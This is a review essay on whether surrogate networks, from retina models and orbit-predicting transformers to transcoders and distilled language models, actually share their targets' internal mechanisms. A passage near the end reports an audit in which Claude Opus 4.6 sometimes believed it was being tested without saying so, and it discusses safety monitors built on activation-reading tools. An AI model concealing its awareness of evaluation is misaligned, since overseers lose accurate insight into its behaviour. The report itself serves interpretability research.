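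The right architecture had the highest score for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, the best match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network. A neuroscientist who trusted that score would wrongly conclude that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. Some researchers have argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predict its neurons better.

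A second score, *centred kernel alignment*, compares how two systems' responses vary across a set of images. It ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target layer. To measure how clearly a score singles out the right candidate, they used an identifiability index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

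Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the right candidate's score and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average of the other candidates' scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give an index of only 0.14.

The index was higher for natural photographs and synthetic objects than for texture and noise images, even in the early layers that neuroscientists compare with V1 and V2. Brain-Score has used texture and noise images for those two areas. But Han and colleagues had only 135 such images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds, so some of the difference may come from the smaller sample.

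Neuroscientists often want to identify a general feature of the architecture rather than find an exact match. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets, none of which was among the candidates. In many layers, neither score could reliably distinguish convolution from attention. With linear fits, for example, the two classes did not differ significantly in six layers of ResNet34. The variation within each class was large, so the answer could depend on which few networks a researcher tried.

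The results are somewhat encouraging because the scores usually identified an exact copy of the architecture, but the candidates are unlikely to include an exact copy of a brain's architecture. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicts neurons in the monkey brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. A better score on the same kind of test might therefore add little evidence about architecture. They recommend checking the anatomy separately and designing images for which rival architectures predict different responses.

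### Orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers targets with a simpler mechanism than any brain. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance.

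The researchers then studied how the network generalised from small amounts of new data. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn other quantities that depend on the same masses, relative positions and velocities. They made 100 small datasets of such quantities and *fine-tuned* the network on each one, continuing its training on the new task. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

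They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force. Its predictions were poor even after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to describe the network's predicted forces. Searches on five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

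Vafa and colleagues interpret the five formulas as evidence that the network uses different rules for different data. The formulas don't establish this, because any search for a short formula will give unstable results if the predictions are bad enough, whether or not the network uses several rules. The network's poor generalisation is better evidence for their interpretation.

They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Several kinds of network learned to predict legal moves, and their first choice was legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but the board it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. The theory of causal states would suggest this, since training had rewarded the networks only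 for predicting the next move.

#### Did the test erase the answer?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so if a network fails a test after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning itself might be the cause. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They fitted one linear function to predict the force from the activity in a late layer, then tested it on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after they fine-tuned the whole network.

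They also identified a likely cause in the fine-tuning data, which contained stars of only one mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. As the network adapted to the fine-tuning data, its units became less informative about speed and distance, and Newton's law cannot be written without distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. A linear function of their activity predicted the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, although the original networks had learned almost nothing about that energy.

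The reply weakens the evidence that the orbit network lacks information about force, but it doesn't show that the network uses force to predict orbits. Force depends on position and mass, so a network could contain enough information to estimate force while predicting orbits in another way. An interchange test would change the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changed with it, but Internò and colleagues did not run one.

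#### Two positions instead of a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what would make a transformer learn Newton's mechanism. They first looked at how Vafa and colleagues had represented position. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin began with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear function of these lists explained only 86% of the variance in position. This imprecision makes distances hard to calculate in the first layers, though later layers may improve the representation.

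Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. Small errors then accumulated from step to step, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely prevented this. The resulting networks predicted orbits better than the ones that used binned coordinates, but they still did not learn Newton's mechanism.

The decisive change was to the number of past positions that the network could use. If $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf a_i$ is the acceleration, then for small steps

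$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a_i$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is the correction due to gravity. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a planet at a distance of 1 has an acceleration of 1 and $\Delta t$ is 0.2, so the correction is about 0.04. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out this correction to predict accurately, but one that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

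The researchers used linear functions to look for both kinds of quantity inside the networks. The table shows the approximate share of variance explained by the best layer.

| Positions available to the network | Forces | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less like Newtonian mechanics.

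The correlation of 0.91 in the reply to Vafa and colleagues corresponds to about 83% of the variance. Liu and colleagues found 90% for force in a network that seems to fit ellipses. The two experiments used different data and tests, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a moderately good reading of force is compatible with Kepler's method.

The repair depended on the researchers already knowing the answer. They restricted the network to two positions because Newton's equation needs only two, and they looked for forces because they knew forces mattered. They describe the restriction as a general preference for local rules, which might also help with unfamiliar systems. They only speculate that the Newtonian network would predict better in conditions far from its training data.

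### Proteins with altered binding sites

For most proteins, nobody knows the exact sequence of events in folding or binding, but chemists know enough to predict the effects of some changes. *Co-folding* networks predict the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule, or *ligand*, that attaches to it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) describes tests of four such networks (AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) on proteins with deliberately altered binding sites.

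One test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies much of a cell's energy. Positively charged parts of the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The researchers replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removed the main forces that attract ATP to the site, so a prediction based on physics should change a great deal. The networks still tended to put ATP in its usual place.

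ATP appears in many of the structures used for training, and the networks may have learned where it usually binds, so the researchers also tested MEK1, a protein whose structure was in none of the training sets. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a related failure, in which the predicted shape of the protein itself can stay the same after mutations that should change it.

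The ligand test is an imperfect test of physics because a co-folding network has to place the ligand somewhere, even if the two molecules would not bind in reality, and the old site may still be the least bad position. A wrong placement is stronger evidence if the network is also confident in it, or if the altered site leaves no room for the ligand. Because the test examines only outputs, it can show that a network's predictions do not depend on the forces as they should, but not what the network computes instead.

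The predictions can still be useful for ordinary proteins. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new ligands in which AlphaFold2's structures led to about as many ligands as experimental structures did, and of similar quality. Natural proteins rarely lose all the important parts of a binding site at once, so a network can do well on them without learning what each part contributes.

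### A retina model that matches real cells

The best-known case in which a network trained on a neural circuit's responses turned out to resemble the circuit comes from the retina. The retina has a fairly simple layout, in which light-sensitive cells pass signals to *bipolar cells*, which pass them to *ganglion cells*, whose fibres run to the brain. Other cells carry signals sideways. These include *amacrine cells*, most of which inhibit their neighbours.

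Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted a model with one layer of hidden subunits to 40 minutes of ganglion cells' responses to random flicker. The subunits are ordinary hidden units that receive the recent image as input. The model predicted spikes 53% better than a model without subunits. Its subunits also resembled bipolar cells in number and in the area of the image they responded to, although the training data included no recordings from bipolar cells.

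#### Reducing the network to a circuit

Hidenori Tanaka, Surya Ganguli and colleagues used a deeper model, a three-layer convolutional network trained on ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), they developed a method for finding which of the network's many hidden units produce the response to a particular stimulus.

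They start with a blank stimulus and raise its strength gradually to the full stimulus $x$. At each strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they calculate how sensitive the output $f$ is to each hidden unit in the first layer. If unit $j$ has weights $w_j$ and its weighted sum is $h_j$, its total contribution is

$$A_j = (w_j \cdot x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{\alpha x} d\alpha$$

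The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the response to $x$ and the response to the blank stimulus. For example, suppose the output is $h_1 - h_2 - 1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. On a blank screen both units are at 0, so the output is 0. At full strength $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the output is 1. The output starts to rise only when the stimulus reaches half its full strength. Over the remaining half, the first unit contributes $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and the second contributes $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. Their sum is 1, which equals the difference between the two outputs.

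A convolutional network repeats each filter across the image, so the researchers can then add the contributions of all the units that share a filter. This reduces thousands of units to a handful of unit types. The researchers keep only the types with large contributions and build a small circuit from them, which they can compare with what physiologists have proposed for the real retina.

Tanaka and colleagues applied the method to several surprising responses, including the omitted stimulus response, in which a ganglion cell fires because a flash is missing from a regular series. Another is a burst of firing just after a moving object reverses direction. The circuits they extracted were consistent with earlier explanations, and one suggested a new mechanism. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a later study of the mouse retina, credits this kind of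 dissection with explaining how these two responses and a third, polarity reversal, arise from simpler steps in the circuit.

#### How strong is the match?

The method would produce a small circuit from almost any convolutional network, so a plausible circuit isn't enough evidence. Better evidence comes from cells that the network was not trained to predict. In later work on three-layer models, published in *Neuron* in 2023, Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus, Ganguli and colleagues compared the hidden units with separate recordings of cells between the retina's input and its output, and found high correlations. Cao and Yamins would want more, including a comparison between the cells of different retinas, but the study directly tested hidden units that had not been trained to match those recordings.

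The evidence still has gaps. Comparing each recorded cell with a large number of hidden units will produce some good matches by chance. Calculating a unit's contribution also may not show what would happen if the corresponding cell were silenced in a living retina, since other cells might compensate for its absence. The extracted circuits are best seen as specific hypotheses to test by silencing those cells.

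A network's layers also leave out processes inside each cell. In *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation* (2024), Idrees, Manookin and colleagues built a model of adaptation, the process by which cells adjust their sensitivity, into such networks. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) uses what is known about a circuit's general anatomical layout to work out its finer connections.

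### What went with correspondence

The cases differ in how much of the target the researchers could observe and how much they built into the network. The table also includes the seven-layer surrogate of the layer 5 cell.

| Target | Training data | Structure built in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward chain | 5% of the neurons, and the input | A few hidden variables | A false line attractor |
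| Zebrafish circuit | Simulated activity | None from the wiring | Main input largely missed |
| Zebrafish circuit | Simulated activity | Which neurons connect between two groups | Correct pattern of connections |
| Orbits | Positions | Up to 100 past positions | Ellipses clearer than forces |
| Orbits | Positions | Only two past positions | Forces almost exact |
| Retina | Ganglion cells' responses | Three layers, repeated local filters | Hidden units like real cells |
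| Layer 5 cell | All inputs, spikes and voltage at the soma | Same rules at every moment | No shared inner variable found |

More complete observation of a system did not reliably produce a model that matched its mechanism better. The surrogate of the layer 5 cell had access to every input spike, but the retina models, trained on the responses of only a few ganglion cells, matched the parts of their target much more closely. Observing the inside of a system can still help, as the theory of connectomes suggests, because it rules out some of the alternative models that fit equally well.

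The two pairs in the table, for the zebrafish circuit and for orbits, are more informative than comparisons between different targets. In each pair, researchers changed the structure built into the model, and the match improved. The retina has no such clean comparison. Its models match partly because it has few stages between input and output, so a three-layer network has fewer ways to go wrong. The same approach may not work for a deeper circuit.

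Built-in structure helps only if it is correct, and a good fit may not reveal that it is wrong. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) gives an example with three simulated bodies that attract one another. The researchers designed a network in which the force is proportional to the coupling strength $G$, so reversing the sign of $G$ turns attraction into repulsion. They then trained it on a world in which the force is proportional to $G^2$, so reversing the sign changes nothing. The network fitted the data as well as it had when its assumption was true, but it wrongly predicted that reversing the sign would reverse the force.

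McCormick (2026) argues in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that this is normal when flexible models learn from observation alone, because many incompatible mechanisms produce almost the same relationships within the range of the data. The structure then has to come from another source, which was anatomy for the retina and a known physical law for the orbits. Experiments that change the target can also supply it. In a related test with the same kind of simulation, a network with no built-in force law correctly predicted the effect of reversing $G$ once its training data included both signs of $G$.

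## Networks that stand in for parts of language models

Researchers can read every weight in a language model, record every unit and change any value while the model runs, which no physiologist can do with a retina. Some still train a second network to imitate parts of the first, because the original is hard to interpret when many of its units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is *superposition*, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has units must spread each concept over many units.

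### How a transcoder works

Besides its attention step, each layer of a transformer usually has a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that works on each position in the text separately. Both read the residual stream and add their results to it. A *transcoder* is a surrogate for one MLP. To make one, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the numbers $x$ that enter the MLP and the numbers $y$ that leave it. They then train a network with a single, much wider hidden layer to predict $y$ from $x$:

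$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Training minimises the error $\|\hat y - y\|^2$ plus a *sparsity penalty*, which grows with the number of active hidden units and how active they are. The hidden units are called *features*, and because of the penalty only a few are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Researchers can then trace how one feature affects another. Feature $i$ adds its activity $a_i$ times a fixed list of numbers $d_i$ to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer reads the stream with fixed weights $e_j$, so the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. If $a_i = 2$, $d_i = (1,\,0.5)$ and $e_j = (0.6,\,0.4)$, the contribution is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$.

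*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders' features were at least as readable and faithful as those of *sparse autoencoders*, an older kind of surrogate that reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity.

The surrogate of the layer 5 cell was trained on almost none of the cell's internal values, whereas transcoders are trained on the correct values at every MLP. If they predict these values well, they and the language model share a runnable description with many intermediate variables, so the coarse-graining argument does not apply at that level. A transcoder may still compute $y$ from $x$ differently from the MLP.

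### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once. They work at the AI company Anthropic, and their targets were an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

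$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active for each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active for each token, and an error of 21.7%.

A *replacement model* is the language model run with these predictions in place of its MLPs' outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on easier text.

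Errors in one layer change the input to the next, and they can accumulate. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the main correction, which adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat y^{\,\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$$

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each of the others. The local model then reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error term $\varepsilon$ would make the match exact even if the transcoder were bad.

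The error term also stays constant when the researchers change something in the network. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the features account for 4.4 of it, leaving an error of 0.6. If a change earlier in the network lowers the MLP's true output to 3 and the features' share to 2.8, the local model still adds the 0.6 and predicts 3.4.

The researchers draw the result as an *attribution graph*, with active features as nodes and their contributions as arrows. Error terms are nodes with arrows leading out but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains them. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output ran through features from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Haiku refused another prompt, a request in scrambled spelling for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on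 the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not explain the refusal.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

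### Testing a graph on the original model

Because the replacement may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In one test, they gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, one path estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for sums near 92. In another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

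The researchers then reversed the sign of the features for a final 6 in the original model. The rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the estimate near 92 hardly changed. Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The test is better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of the digits.

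Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B by the right amount, because the arrow from A to B was calculated from the same fixed weights. Only the later effects, on C and on the output, can show that the graph is wrong. The researchers also tried each change over several ranges of layers and usually kept the range with the largest effect.

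Their broader measurements show a weaker match than the single cases. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

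The largest transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs most accurately, but they seemed to do slightly worse than smaller ones in this comparison. Choosing a transcoder by reconstruction error alone could therefore favour one that responds less like the original when researchers change something inside it.

### A memory that the original does not have

Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for a match between the mechanisms of the replacement and the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a reason to expect a fairly good match, but also an example in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the original's. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory must agree after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder that has to match each layer is likely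 to use a mechanism close to the original's.

The original is a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, it computes

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists finds almost exactly the original's two units for each number. Olah next made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again. When it made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder already developed an extra feature that contributes

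$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature equals 1 when the input is $p$, because $p \cdot p = 3$, and it outputs the whole of $p$ at once. It is inactive on most other lists. No part of the original responds specially to $p$, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the original has not.

Memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty, because it takes one active feature where the faithful solution takes three. The features for the first three numbers must then be inactive on $p$. This can be done, for example, by replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, and likewise for the other two. The altered features still give the right answer when only one of the three numbers is positive and the other two are 0. They fail on inputs such as $(0, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, where the original outputs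 two 1s and they output two halves. If most numbers are 0, such inputs are rare and add little to the average error. Olah found that the memorising feature depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strong the penalty was.

Changing the first input from 1 to 0 exposes the problem, because the altered features fail on the resulting list. The obvious intervention of subtracting the extra feature's contribution from the original's output on the input $p$ would miss it, because this removes $(1, 1, 1)$, exactly as the transcoder predicts.

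Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. The *Jacobian* is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, with only the memorising feature active in the transcoder, the two tables are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

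Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. Olah adds the sum of the squared differences, here 6, to the training loss. This sum can be estimated with less computation by comparing how the two networks respond to small changes in random directions. The method trains the transcoder on small interventions, much as Dyer and colleagues trained their epidemic surrogates on lockdowns.

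In the toy example the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly wrong. A transcoder might also correct its derivatives without becoming faithful, by using barely active features with large weights. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. The example shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful even when it imitates only a single layer, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in language models.

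### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model's computation in more ways, because a feature in an early layer can produce a later layer's output directly. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produce the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small Boolean network with a known circuit.

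The three-bit XOR target shows why. Suppose one layer computes $s$, the XOR of the first two bits, and the next computes the output $y$. For the input 100, a faithful transcoder has one active feature that writes $s = 1$ and another that reads $s$ and writes $y = 1$. A cross-layer transcoder can take a shortcut, using one feature that responds only to 100 and writes both values. Averaged over all eight inputs, the shortcut has 0.75 active features and the faithful version has 1, so a penalty on active features favours the shortcut, even though it needs six features in total instead of four. Both reproduce $s$ and $y$ exactly, but if a researcher sets $s$ to 0 between the layers, the target's output for 100 changes to 0 while the shortcut's stays at 1.

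Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these steps into features in layer 1. Its graph is much easier to read, but if the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer, the graph cannot show it.

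### What a distilled network keeps

In *distillation*, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The student is a surrogate for a whole language model, and researchers can examine the inside of both. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on the task of continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. They removed attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step, and measured how much the model's preference for the right number fell.

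| Role of the head | GPT-2 | Effect of removal | DistilGPT-2 | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | −28% | None found | |
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | −33% | Layer 2, head 4 | −88% |
| Carries numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | −42% | Layer 3, head 11 | −73% |
| Attends to the last number to find the next | Layer 9, head 1 | −35% | Layer 4, head 1 | −78% |

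The student kept three of the four heads but depended on each much more than the teacher did. It also seemed to do the work of two of the teacher's MLPs with one. In two other pairs of models, removing a component also harmed the student more than the teacher on average. This makes students more fragile, though one would expect something like this in a network with fewer components.

The table does not prove that imitation alone reproduces a teacher's mechanism. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) points out that DistilGPT-2 started as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. In all three pairs, the matching heads have the same index within their layers. With 12 heads in each layer, that would happen by chance about once in 1,700 times, so the student probably inherited these heads and kept them during training.

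Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same teacher and student on two other tasks. The first is to give a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The student was 87.3% accurate and the teacher 94.0%. The attention patterns of the student's head 1 in layer 4 and the teacher's head 1 in layer 9, which Haskins and Adams had matched on number sequences, had a correlation of 0.945. The second task is to choose which of two names completes a sentence. The teacher was right 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing, and none of the student's heads performed the function of the teacher's "name movers".

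Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if it fits into the student's six layers. They studied only two circuits in one pair of models, so this is a conjecture. The student's predictions on names were wrong, so the failure there isn't a case of accurate prediction with a different mechanism. But the student still writes fluently, which shows how an average over ordinary text can hide the loss of a particular ability.

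Haskins and Adams also proposed a score for how well a student's components match the teacher's:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T, c_S)\,\big(1 - |I_T(c_T) - I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

$M$ is the set of matched pairs of components, $S$ is the similarity of their activity, and $I_T$ and $I_S$ are their influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each network has a value of 1. Haskins and Adams report that the performance gap between teacher and student is a poor guide to this score. But the score can also mislead, because two components with similar activity count as a match even if neither influences the task. On the task with two names, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92, although their figures imply that the student's output favored the wrong name on average.

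Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, provide better evidence about what imitation teaches. Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and their students had 1 billion and 3 billion. The task was to remember which object is in which box, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit. They paired heads in the two networks whose removal had similar effects on accuracy. They trained some students on the teacher's answers alone. For others, they added a term to the loss that rewarded similar activity in the paired heads. The results for the smaller student were:

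| | Before training | Answers only | Answers and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of paired heads' activity | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation of paired heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on answers improved the student's accuracy but barely brought its heads closer to the teacher's. The rise to 0.71 is unsurprising because the extra term rewarded it. The rise in the last row is more informative because the researchers measured it by intervening on the heads and did not train for it. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 0.58, so the benefit depended on matching the right heads. The method works only when someone has already found the teacher's circuit.

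### From complete mechanisms to readable states

By late 2026, two of the groups that had tried to reverse-engineer whole language models had changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described its shift towards more immediate problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

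Lindsey reports that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been hard to obtain, and that tools for translating its internal activity into text have made better progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two copies of the language model. One copy turns a list of activations $h$ into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a list $\hat h$. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$.

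This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could converge on wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

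A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged derivatives to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. Both versions describe what a layer's activity contains, but not how the model computes it, which a transcoder is meant to show.

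Other researchers want to do without a second network. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of unreadable neurons, and that researchers can study a model's neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that MLP neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

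If this approach works, nobody will have to ask whether a feature exists in the original model, because every neuron is already part of it. A researcher's description of a neuron could still be wrong, and would need the same kind of test as a transcoder's graph.

### Using a replacement to find hypotheses

The best defence of transcoders is also that their results can be tested. Ameisen and colleagues use a graph to choose, from millions of possible interactions, a few to test on the original model, rather than asking readers to accept the graph because the replacement predicts well. For the prompt about 36 and 59, they used the graph to choose which features to reverse and to predict how the others should respond. A wrong prediction wastes an experiment, but experiments on a language model are easy to run. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, presents replications and extensions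 of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

The defence covers only the hypotheses that someone tests, and only to the extent that the test could have failed. Most graphs contain many more arrows than anyone checks, and they can leave out the important part. For example, Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress. Its answer to a question about Michael Jordan depends partly on those features being inactive, and the graphs normally omit inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", for whom the features stay active.

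## What can be learned from a surrogate whose parts do not correspond

Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder to choose experiments, without assuming that it works like the original model. The surrogate of the layer 5 cell could be used the same way, but Beniaguev and colleagues also draw conclusions about the neuron from the network itself. They treat its weights, to which Cao and Yamins give no physical meaning, as evidence about how dendrites influence firing, and its size as evidence about how complicated a neuron is. Some of these conclusions need only an accurate network, while others would need one whose parts match the cell's.

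### What the weights and the NMDA experiment support

A surrogate's weights can have a physical meaning when its parts correspond to parts of the system, as in the network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. The researchers recovered the membrane time constant from that network's weights and could check it because they had set it themselves. An individual weight in the seven-layer network has no known counterpart in the cell, so nobody can check it this way.

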